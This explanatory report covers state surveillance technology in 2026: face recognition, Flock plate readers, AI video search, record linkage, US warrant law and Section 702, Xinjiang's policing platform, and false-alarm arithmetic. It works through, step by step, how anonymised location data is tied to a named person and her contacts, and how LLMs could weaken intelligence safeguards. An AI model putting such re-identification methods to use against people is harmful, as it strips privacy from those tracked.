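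ICE plans a second app, for local police who carry out immigration enforcement on its behalf. About 1,300 police agencies take part in this enforcement programme, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). The app compares a face with more than 250 million records, then shows the officer either an instruction not to detain the person or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. An officer who sees only the instruction can't tell how close the match was. The department's document gives a launch date of September 2025, but 404 Media could not establish whether local police had received the app.

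The department has also used face recognition on protesters. Its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in June 2026 that it had identified people at protests in Newark, New Jersey, who had also attended protests in Oregon.

China uses fixed cameras on a much larger scale, with over 600 million, or roughly three for every seven people, according to Schneier (2026) in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*. He describes the case of Lao Duan, whom the authorities had blacklisted after he lost his job and couldn't repay his loans. When Lao Duan visited Beijing, the city's system recognised his face at a road junction. One case can't show how reliably the network finds people, and the camera total doesn't show how many of the cameras have face recognition.

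### From number plates to a record of movements

Number plates are easier to match than faces because they are designed to be read and no two cars in a state should have the same one. A plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, converts the plate to text and stores it with the time and place. Software compares each reading with a list of wanted vehicles and alerts the police to a match.

Number plate readings also accumulate into a record of a car's movements. For example, cameras might record a grey Honda near a housing estate at 7.40 every weekday morning, beside a hospital at 8.05, and on Thursday evenings outside a hall where a support group for alcoholics meets. Anyone who sorts these readings by time can guess where the driver lives, works and gets help. But the plate identifies only the car's registered owner, and the driver may be someone else, such as the owner's daughter.

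Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, runs the largest such network in the United States. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* describes a tool called multi geo search, which links sightings of one car into a trail. Another tool looks for cars that travel together. Software can do this by counting how often two vehicles pass the same cameras within a minute or two of each other, but two strangers with the same commute will also have a high count. One shared trip along a quiet road at 3 a.m. is better evidence that two cars are travelling together than twenty along a motorway at rush hour. The method is older than Flock, and Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, recalls that the NSA used location data to find phones that were often near each other.

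Flock had more than 120,000 cameras in August 2026, the company told Axios (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). Volunteers had mapped about 110,000 of them by 20 August, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026), so the company's figure is believable. The campaign group Young Americans for Liberty, citing the *Washington Post*, reports Flock's own estimate of 20 billion plate scans a month. That is about 5,500 scans per camera per day, or about 70 a month for each of the roughly 290 million vehicles registered in the US if the scans were spread evenly.

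Police can search this database without a warrant, and many agencies share their data across state lines. The cameras upload a vehicle's plate, model, colour and bumper stickers, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). These details help when a witness remembers only a red pickup with a fishing sticker. City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* tells residents that Flock collects only the plate, the time, the place and basic vehicle details. It doesn't mention the stickers, or the drivers and pedestrians whom BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* says the cameras also capture.

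Plate readers can confuse similar characters, especially on dirty or damaged plates. If they misread only one plate in a thousand, Flock's network would still store 20 million wrong readings a month. A correct reading can also mislead police, for instance if a stolen car has been returned to its owner but is still on the alert list. R Street Institute's *Forget the Singularity* treats inaccuracy as a worse problem than abuse, citing an audit of Los Angeles's 2,000 cameras. The audit discusses 161 alerts over two months that officers had confirmed as accurate plate matches, but this establishes only that the plates were on the list.

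On 13 August Flock said it would cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, except for evidence in a case. At the average rate above, that would shorten a car's stored trail from about 70 readings to 16. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that by 1 January officers will also have to enter a case code before each search, and every police customer will have to use a tool that detects unusual searches.

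The changes followed a series of abuses. The *Washington Post* had found nearly 50 cases of officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras, many of them to follow partners, former partners or relatives. In Savannah, Georgia, the police department fired six employees that week after Flock's audit tool, which was optional at the time, exposed improper searches. A search under a genuine case code may still be improper, however. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, which is suing over the cameras, argues that judges rather than police officers should decide on searches.

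Many towns have left Flock's network altogether. TechSpot reports that 90 jurisdictions ended their contracts in August alone. When a town leaves, other members can no longer search its readings, but towns that leave don't always stop using cameras. Denver, for example, dropped Flock in February and hired a competitor, Axon, under new rules on storage and sharing.

### What the plate readers have achieved

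Flock says it aided about a million police investigations last year and helped find about 10,000 missing people. Raleigh's figures for 2025 are 176 leads, 134 cases cleared (92 by arrest), 87 stolen vehicles recovered and six missing people found. Police also used the cameras to search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University.

The cameras very likely help in some cases, such as finding a stolen car when police know its plate. But "aided" could mean anything from a decisive lead to a search that confirmed what detectives already knew, and we can't tell from these figures how many cases police would have solved anyway. Schneier and Cohn (2026), in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, object that a database hit counts as a solved crime in Flock's data. They say that nobody has comprehensively analysed whether police use of mass surveillance makes people safer. Both are long-standing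 critics of mass surveillance, but their point about hits is sound. A useful test would compare the number of convictions or people found in similar cases with and without access to the cameras.

### Searching video in plain language

Older video software could detect only what its developers had trained it to detect, such as a car or an abandoned bag. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, quotes someone in the industry who called such products "sold and marketed way beyond real-life performance". Newer systems accept a description in ordinary words. Their designs differ, but one can work like this:

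1. Software takes frames from the video and cuts out each person and vehicle.
2. A model gives every cut-out an embedding. Its developers trained it on pictures with captions, so that a picture and a sentence describing it get similar numbers.
3. An operator types "man in a green coat with a violin case". The model converts the words into an embedding too, and software lists the pictures with the closest numbers.
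4. A larger model that reads images examines the best results and answers further questions, such as whether the man left the case behind.

Searching for a person by their coat can work on footage that is useless for face recognition, because a coat is visible in a single frame and covers many more pixels than a face. Behaviour is harder to search for, because a model has to compare several frames in sequence to find one person handing a bag to another. To find a car that keeps returning to the same spot, the system must recognise it each time.

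US police already use the simpler kind of search. Officers have used Flock's version, FreeForm, at least hundreds of times to look for people, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. One typed "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras, and some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Flock says its plate readers don't recognise faces or identify people, but an officer who finds someone on enough cameras can follow them to their car and read the plate. Flock is also adding live video and 15-second clips, according to the ACLU of Maine.

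At least one European government uses AI to search camera footage for behaviour. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an official who calls this "the holy grail of surveillance" and says, "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects". The quotation comes from a *Financial Times* investigation, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). According to the investigation, the official's country uses the technology in its cities, and intelligence officers can search for people who have changed clothes several times in a day or for a recently repainted vehicle. The investigation doesn't name the official or the country, or give the number of cameras or arrests, so it is evidence that the technology is used but not that it works. EU law restricts live face recognition by police, but searching for behaviour doesn't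 require recognising faces.

Procurement records show that China is buying similar systems, with cameras and software that interpret scenes, identify patterns of behaviour and retrieve footage in response to written prompts.

### What video search has found and missed

According to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, which draws partly on a person briefed on the operation, Israeli intelligence hacked Tehran's traffic cameras and used AI to study the habits of senior officials' bodyguards. This reportedly helped establish when and where Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would meet his aides on 28 February 2026, and an attack killed him there. Israel combined the footage with other intelligence, including human sources, so outsiders can't tell how much the video search contributed.

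Iran had also hacked cameras in Israel, but people familiar with the matter said it got limited use from them because it couldn't process the continuous stream of images. A government that installs cameras to watch its own people may therefore be helping any enemy with better software. After Khamenei's death, Russia shut down parts of the surveillance system that protects Vladimir Putin while engineers tried to isolate it from the internet.

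Rotem Abeles, a co-founder of the vendor Airis, says that AI has cut this kind of work "from days to minutes". CTech's *How Israel's AI surveillance breakthrough in Iran is reshaping global intelligence* describes Airis's product as combining video from traffic cameras, drones and body-worn cameras. The time saving is plausible, since a person would otherwise have to watch the footage, but the claim doesn't measure how many relevant clips the software misses.

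Israel and its allies devoted vast resources to the long search for Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas in Gaza, including software that looked for his long stride in crowds. Yet soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the army called a chance encounter. A drone filmed him in his last moments, but he was not recognised because he was wearing goggles and had wrapped a scarf round his head. Video models have improved since then, but a scarf still hides a face, and cameras record very little of someone who stays indoors and sends handwritten notes.

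Models that match pictures with text have also had trouble telling who does what to whom. In 2022 Tristan Thrush and colleagues tested several on Winoground, a set of 400 puzzles in which two pictures must be matched with two captions that use the same words in a different order. None did much better than chance. Newer models score much higher, but a system that has to index millions of frames may use a small model to save money. Such a model could confuse a guard handing a bag to a visitor with a visitor handing a bag to a guard.

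Even a perfect description of someone's behaviour does not establish their motive. Airis's system can search for people carrying large nylon bags at night, as smugglers do, but people taking washing to a launderette do the same. A car that passes a bank four times may be driven by a robber or by someone looking for a parking space. More cameras might settle the question by showing where the car went next, but the operator would then have to track a driver who may be innocent.

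## How governments use AI to join records about people

A face or a number plate is much more useful to an official who can also look up the person's address, job, travel and friends. Governments hold a lot of this information, and they can buy or intercept more. Most of it is in separate databases that different offices created for purposes such as paying benefits or issuing visas. Software can combine those databases, and an LLM can answer questions about the combined records.

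### How separate records become a profile

The first task is to decide which entries refer to the same person. This is easy when two databases share a reliable identifier, such as a passport number. Otherwise software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, which may contain errors or be out of date. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method in 1969. For each field, it compares the chance that two records agree if they belong to the same person with the chance that they agree if they belong to different people. Dividing the first chance by the second shows how much an agreement raises the odds of a match.

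Suppose an agency has a person's visa file and wants to find that person in a state database of 10 million people. If the person appears there once, the odds that any given entry is theirs are about 1 to 10 million before the software compares any details. The software then finds an entry with the same surname and birth date but a different ZIP code.

| Comparison | Chance if it is the same person | Chance if it is someone else | Effect on the odds |
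| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same surname | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | × 950 |
| Same date of birth | 95% | 1 in 25,000 | × 23,750 |
| Different ZIP code | 20% | 99.9% | × 0.2 |

Together these multiply the odds by about 4.5 million, which brings them to 0.45 to 1, or a 31% chance that the entry belongs to the same person. So it probably belongs to somebody else, even though the surname and birth date match. If the ZIP code had matched too, the chance that it was the same person would have been above 99.9%.

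Software then links people who share an address, phone each other, travel together or send each other money. The number of people linked to any one person grows quickly with each step. If everyone has 50 contacts and no two people have a contact in common, about 2,500 people are two steps from that person and about 120,000 are three steps away.

Officials can't read that many files, so software scores them. It may simply add a point for each recent record that gives the same address, or it may use a model trained on past cases.

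An LLM lets an official search the combined records by asking questions in ordinary language. It turns each question into database searches and writes an answer from the results. An official can ask "Which of his relatives crossed the border this year?" without knowing where border crossings are recorded, but may not notice if the software mixes up two cousins.

### From a location trail to a list of contacts

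Many phone apps record their users' locations, and data brokers, companies that collect and sell records about people, buy and resell those locations. A typical record contains a place, a time and, instead of a name, the phone's advertising ID, a string of characters that lets advertisers recognise the phone.

Suppose an agency buys a month of these records for one city. The people in this example are invented.

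1. **Home.** One phone spent 26 of 30 nights at the same house on Alder Street.
2. **Name.** Voter and property records list three adults there: Denise Hall, her husband Mark and their lodger Owen.
3. **Workplace.** The phone spent 19 weekdays at a nursing home, and a state register lists Denise as a nurse. Say the chance of that pattern is 80% for Denise's phone and 1% for each of the others. The chance that the phone is hers is then 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 98%.
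4. **Contacts.** Software looks for phones that were within 20 metres of hers for half an hour on at least three days, away from her home and work. It finds four and names their owners in the same way. One is her sister and two are friends from church. The fourth is Paul, whose son has swimming lessons at the same time as her daughter. Denise and Paul have never spoken.
5. **Question.** An official asks whether the nurse on Alder Street knows anyone who goes to protests. Paul's phone was at one that month, so the LLM replies that one of Denise's four regular contacts attended a protest.

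Every record in this example is accurate, but the answer is wrong about Denise. The official would discover the error only by asking what "contact" meant.

Real location trails can be harder to match to a name, because a block of flats may have 200 residents and many phones report their location only now and then. But leaving out the name protects people much less than it seems to. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the records of 1.5 million phone users and found that four points, each a rough place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. Resetting the advertising ID doesn't help Denise for long, because her phone is still on Alder Street at night.

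### Why US agencies often need no warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge issues one if there is probable cause. In the 1970s the Supreme Court made a large exception, the third-party doctrine, under which people lose this protection for information they give to a company, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial.

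In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a phone company's records of which masts a customer's phone had used, and held that the government needed a warrant to obtain a week or more of them. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union. Police had used a warrant to make Google hand over data on the phones within 150 metres, and Google eventually gave them three names. Google's records gave a phone's position to within about 20 metres, roughly every two minutes. The Court extended *Carpenter*'s protection, ruling 6–3 that obtaining such data is a search, however short the period. It left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

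Both cases concerned data that the government had forced a company to hand over. Agencies maintain that they don't need a warrant for data they buy, and Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes that courts have not yet ruled directly on the question. This gap is known as the data broker loophole.

Many US agencies buy commercial data about people. The FBI buys location data, and Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* lists the Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service and the tax authority among the other buyers. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, describes the military's purchases in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Press reports say that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98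 million downloads, and that several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The Department of Defense has acknowledged that it buys commercial data but has not revealed how much.

Supporters of allowing these purchases argue that nobody is forced to sell and that private buyers can get the same data. Anti-abortion groups, for instance, have used it to target people who visited clinics. *Chatrie* strengthened the argument against the purchases, because the Court reasoned that people don't really share their location with a company just by using a phone normally. If so, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, it makes little sense for the protection to disappear because the government paid for the data.

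They also dismiss a narrower argument from the immigration agency ICE that buying location data raises no Fourth Amendment concern if the data is tied to advertising IDs rather than phone numbers. This argument is weak because, as the Alder Street example shows, an agency can link an ID to a name with a few public records. But they doubt that courts will settle the matter soon. Agencies keep their purchases secret, so few people can challenge them, and the *Chatrie* case is still going on seven years after the robbery.

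### Foreign intelligence that includes Americans' messages

The government also obtains Americans' messages by intercepting foreigners' communications. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require US communications companies to hand over the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. A special court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time but doesn't approve each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports a government estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

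When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message too. They call this "incidental" collection, and the NSA has refused to estimate how much of it there is. The FBI can then search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant. The court that oversees the programme has called the FBI's violations of the search rules "persistent and widespread". The violations included searches for people arrested during protests and for political donors.

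According to the FBI's own figures, its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, the year Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval rules into law. In 2025 they rose 34% to 7,413, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described as a slight increase.

A second authority, Executive Order 12333, is broader and much less visible. In Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Faiza Patel explains that it permits bulk collection abroad without a specific target or court supervision. Under one such programme, known from leaked documents, the NSA recorded almost every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Patel thinks far more is almost certainly collected under the order than under Section 702. That is a reasonable inference from the rules, but no published figure confirms it.

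The main dispute over Section 702 is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the data for an American. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government may read information it lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs no warrant to get a suspect's tax return from the tax authority. The surveillance court has accepted this reasoning four times. But unlike a taxpayer, the person in Ohio did not knowingly send the government anything, and no judge considered whether there was reason to read their messages. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to require a warrant for such searches. The case was before an appeals court when the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* described it.

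### What language models change

Intelligence agencies were combining data long before LLMs existed. Faiza Patel argues in her first July 2026 article, on purchased data, that LLMs make the practice more powerful in three ways.

First, earlier tools mostly joined datasets through shared identifiers, such as a name or phone number, but LLMs can link records without one, as the experiments on pseudonymous accounts showed. Second, analysts used to have to sort information into categories before software could use it, but an LLM can process reports, transcripts and posts as they are. During the Vietnam War, a US Army programme used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. An LLM removes most of that labour. Third, an analyst can start from a trait instead of a person and ask who in a dataset is likely to join a protest or holds "unAmerican" views.

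Her second article concerns intercepted messages, where three rules are supposed to protect Americans:

- **Retention.** Agencies must generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing that it has intelligence value. An LLM could write such justifications in bulk. An official who spent one minute on each could sign about 120,000 in a working year, without giving any of them much thought.
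- **Masking.** Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must make a formal request. A model might work out the name from the other details in the reports, leaving no request on file.
- **Querying.** The search rules apply when somebody types in an American's name, email address or other identifier. An LLM asked who is organising a protest can find that person without anyone entering an identifier.

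If analysts moved from typing names to asking a model general questions, the FBI's official count of searches could fall even as the software examined messages from more Americans.

These arguments are about what the technology makes possible. Faiza Patel does not show that any agency has used an LLM to evade the three rules, and anything the surveillance court has written about AI is classified. An agency could avoid some of the weaknesses by building a system that logs every message the model opens and hides those involving Americans until someone gives a reason. Stopping a model from inferring a masked name would be harder, because the clues are in the text that the analyst is allowed to read.

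She is right, though, that current rules don't require such designs. A 2024 framework for commercial data lets each agency decide which purchases are sensitive and which safeguards those purchases need. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded the previous administration's rules on AI in national security. The replacement requires AI use to respect civil liberties and privacy law but doesn't specify how.

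### Whether the law already forbids mass surveillance

Anthropic wanted its government contract to ban mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's chief technology officer responded that AI contracts need no extra restriction because law and Pentagon policy already bar such surveillance. According to a *New York Times* story cited in EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, the government wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing.

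The Pentagon's statement is partly true. Section 702 cannot be used to target Americans, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of their phone records, and *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* restrict what the government can demand from companies. But the Pentagon doesn't count large purchases of data, or messages collected incidentally, as mass domestic surveillance. Searching a month of purchased location data for an entire city is mass surveillance, and it is legal under the government's current reading of the law.

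### Section 702 and the purchase bills in late 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support for renewing it had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

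Collection has continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and the surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year order in March. The order is unpublished, but Sledge gives its last day as 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government could hardly meet that requirement for 350,000 targets.

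Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress takes over in January. They may try to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants renewal now because "it's going to be a very different 702" if it waits until next year (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). On 12 November, a coalition of 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

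The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. This is a good reason to keep some version of the programme, but it doesn't show how much a warrant rule would hinder intelligence work, because the rule would apply only to searches for information about Americans.

Of the pending bills, H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 unchanged, while S. 3893 would add a warrant requirement and narrow the range of companies that must cooperate. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate never took it up. Similar legislation, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, has not passed either.

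None of the proposed warrant rules would help foreigners. A German who uses an American email service could still become a target, and analysts could still search the German's messages without a warrant. End-to-end encryption would protect that person more, because a company can't hand over messages it can't read, although it can still disclose who contacted whom and when.

### How US immigration officers use joined records

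The best-documented US example of joined records leading to action against people is in immigration enforcement. ICE uses ELITE, a tool built by the data analysis company Palantir. 404 Media's *ELITE the Palantir App ICE Uses to Find Neighborhoods to Raid* drew on internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony. The tool receives addresses from several sources, including the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs the main public health insurance programmes.

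*From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that internal material on ELITE describes maps filled with possible deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a confidence score for their current address. Later reporting and testimony indicate that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas, where it believes many such people live. ICE can therefore use it to choose neighbourhoods as well as to find individuals.

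The Department of Homeland Security's inventory entry *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes a far more modest tool, which uses generative AI to extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants. The department first presumed the tool was "high-impact", a category with stricter oversight, then decided it wasn't, because its output is not supposed to be a principal basis for legally significant decisions.

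Both descriptions could be accurate if the inventory covers only the part of ELITE that uses generative AI. Even that part could send officers to the wrong person's home. For example, a rap sheet may list four addresses from ten years, and the model may pick an old one where someone else now lives. The public record doesn't show how often this happens, the full list of data sources the tool uses, or what checks officers make before acting on a lead.

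Oversight of ELITE's users also looks weak. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment for the app, and that ICE gave recruits access before they had passed background checks.

The range of records is growing too. *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) describes internal documents indicating that ICE passed voter data to Palantir, which was preparing to enter it into a surveillance tool it had built for the agency. Voter files usually contain names and addresses, and often birth dates, the fields that matching software needs. People who registered to vote had no reason to expect this use.

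ICE also uses an LLM to summarise tips from the public and help staff find urgent ones, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. The department says this saves time. But a neighbour's accusation may sound more reliable as a tidy summary, so it matters whether analysts still read the original.

### What is known about British intelligence

Much less is public about intelligence agencies. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the London campaign group Privacy International, draws on leaks, procurement notices, policy documents and public statements to examine how Britain's agencies use AI.

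In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA said publicly that their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information "in a sea of data". The British government has allocated £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in technology for national security. The *Financial Times* reported in 2021 that Amazon's cloud business had a contract to host data for Britain's intelligence agencies.

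Privacy International goes further, saying it is likely that AI can gauge people's opinions from what they write, work out who knows whom, track people and predict where they will go, and pick out targets for the agencies. This is plausible, since commercial products offer the same functions, but the evidence above doesn't establish that British agencies use them on any particular group of people. Privacy International also finds that UK law exempts these agencies from many of the rules on AI and data. That finding is easier to check, and it explains why outsiders have to guess how the agencies use AI.

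### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, the region of China where most Uyghurs live, face few legal limits when they join records about people. They use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine information about residents, and they send officers to investigate people the platform flags.

For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the platform's mobile app and had a security company reverse-engineer it. Officials used the app to enter details about each person, from blood type to the colour of their car, and to report anything they thought suspicious. The platform also took in data from checkpoints, cameras and other records. It flagged people for using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than normal or leaving their home area without permission. The code listed 51 network tools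 as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks.

The *China Cables*, leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, show that the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training", the government's term for the internment camps, and arrested another 706.

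Code and internal records are much stronger evidence than a vendor's claims or an outsider's inference. They also show that a government doesn't need advanced AI for this. A rule such as "electricity use above normal" is a simple comparison, and the platform was running years before modern LLMs. The evidence is several years old, so it can't show whether police have since added an LLM. An LLM would let them search officers' written notes by meaning and invent new grounds for suspicion without writing new code.

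### Surveillance tools in OpenAI's reports

*Disrupting Malicious Uses of Our Models*, a February 2025 report by OpenAI, describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users had ChatGPT debug code and write sales material for a tool meant to monitor posts on platforms including X, Facebook and Reddit, especially calls for protests about human rights in China. They claimed that the tool's reports went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in countries such as the United States, Germany and Britain, but OpenAI could not verify this. The tool itself appeared to run on a version of Meta's open-weight Llama model.

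OpenAI reported more cases in October 2025. One user asked for help planning a social media "probe" that would search several platforms for political, ethnic or religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare travel bookings with police records. This would join records about travelers in the same way as in Xinjiang. OpenAI banned the accounts but had no evidence that anyone had built either system.

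In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a campaign against critics abroad. According to those progress reports, the campaign involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and its methods included posing as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident.

These cases are good evidence that people with apparent links to the Chinese state want such tools. But OpenAI sees only what users type into its own products, so it is hard to tell from these cases how many such tools exist or how well they work. The February 2025 group used ChatGPT for coding and marketing and another model for the monitoring, so a ban from ChatGPT could interrupt the developers' work but couldn't shut down the tool.

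## False alarms and mistaken identity

Even an accurate system will usually flag far more innocent people than real targets when it searches a whole population for a few people.

### Why searches for rare targets produce mostly false alarms

Suppose an agency scans the messages of 100 million people to find 1,000 who are planning an attack. Its system has 99% recall, so it finds 990 of them. Its false positive rate, the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, is 0.1%, so it also flags about 100,000 of the other 99,999,000 people. Of the roughly 101,000 people flagged, 990 are planning an attack, a precision of about 1%.

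Bayes' rule gives the result for any such search. If *b* is the base rate (how common the targets are), *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then:

Precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In the example, the base rate *b* is 1 in 100,000 and the false positive rate *f* is 1 in 1,000, so there are about 100 wrong flags for every correct one. Perfect recall would add only ten correct names. To make even half the flags correct, the agency would have to cut the false positive rate to about 1 in 100,000.

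A list that is 1% correct still has some value, because a person on it is nearly a thousand times more likely to be a target than a person chosen at random. If each flag led only to an hour of reading by an analyst, about 50 analysts could work through the list in a year. If police went to every address, they would visit 100,000 innocent people.

The same problem arises on a small scale. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, Grother (2026) gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software that confuses one pair of strangers in a million. With 10,000 visitors a day, the software produces five false matches daily. If one real cheat also comes in, five of that day's six alerts are wrong.

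Intelligence agencies have run searches like the one in the first example. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) mentions SKYNET, an NSA programme that used phone metadata from 55 million people to estimate who had links to terrorism. Leaked NSA slides listed false positive rates of 0.18% for one version and 0.008% for a better one, at settings that missed half of the known targets. Among 55 million people, those rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. One slide showed a high score for Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who travelled to interview militants as part of his job.

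### Why a second check may not help

One remedy is to check everyone on the list again. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it keeps 980 of the 990 targets and about 100 of the 100,000 innocent people. The share of people on the list who are targets rises from 1% to about 91%.

Independence here means that the second check is no more likely to flag an innocent person if the first check has already flagged them. Two checks that use the same evidence are seldom independent. If a message quotes a violent song lyric and the first model takes it for a threat, a second model reading the same words may well make the same mistake. The table shows how quickly the benefit of a second check disappears.

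| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second repeats | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 100 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 49% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 2% |

Using a model from another company helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

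A second check works better if it uses different evidence from the first, such as travel records that show whether the sender of a threat is near the supposed victim. Even then, both sources can contain the same error, for example if the same wrong address was copied into two databases.

### How often face recognition is wrong

Face recognition software has become very good at finding people who are in the gallery. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports an error rate of 0.07% for NEC's software in a 2025 search of 12 million mugshots. NEC's 2024 result, mentioned earlier, was measured at the same false positive rate as the worked example. At that rate, searching for 100,000 people who aren't in the gallery would have produced about 100 false matches.

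Poor images cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that different people's faces can get high similarity scores when the images are shrunk to 32 by 24 pixels. A face in street camera footage may be even smaller.

Errors are also more common for some groups than others. A much-cited 2018 study, *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial products misjudged the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These aren't face recognition error rates, because the products guessed people's sex and didn't identify them. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images and found higher false match rates for women, East Asian and African people, and the old and very young.

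Some products still return far more false matches for some groups than for others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) set each product's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who weren't in the gallery returned a false match. One product then returned false matches in roughly 40% of such searches for East Asian women, a rate about 200 times higher. The gallery contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap. With another product, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a buyer can avoid most of the disparity by choosing carefully.

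NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives mostly come from real similarities between faces and occur even with pristine images. Software trained on few faces from a group may be worse at telling those faces apart.

The number of false matches also depends on who is in the gallery. In a hypothetical example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software mistakes one woman for another once in 100,000 comparisons and one man for another once in 10 million. If police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the gallery, they get about 200 false matches for the women and 8 for the men. Women make up a fifth of the gallery but receive 96% of the false matches. An operator could set the threshold high enough to limit false matches for the group that has the most, but the software would then miss more real matches.

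Results from London show that a live system can have high precision. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and counted 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. That is a precision of 99.5% and about one false alert per 300,000 faces. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black, although ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups. At the same false positive rate, the search of 100 million people would produce about 320 false flags instead of 100,000.

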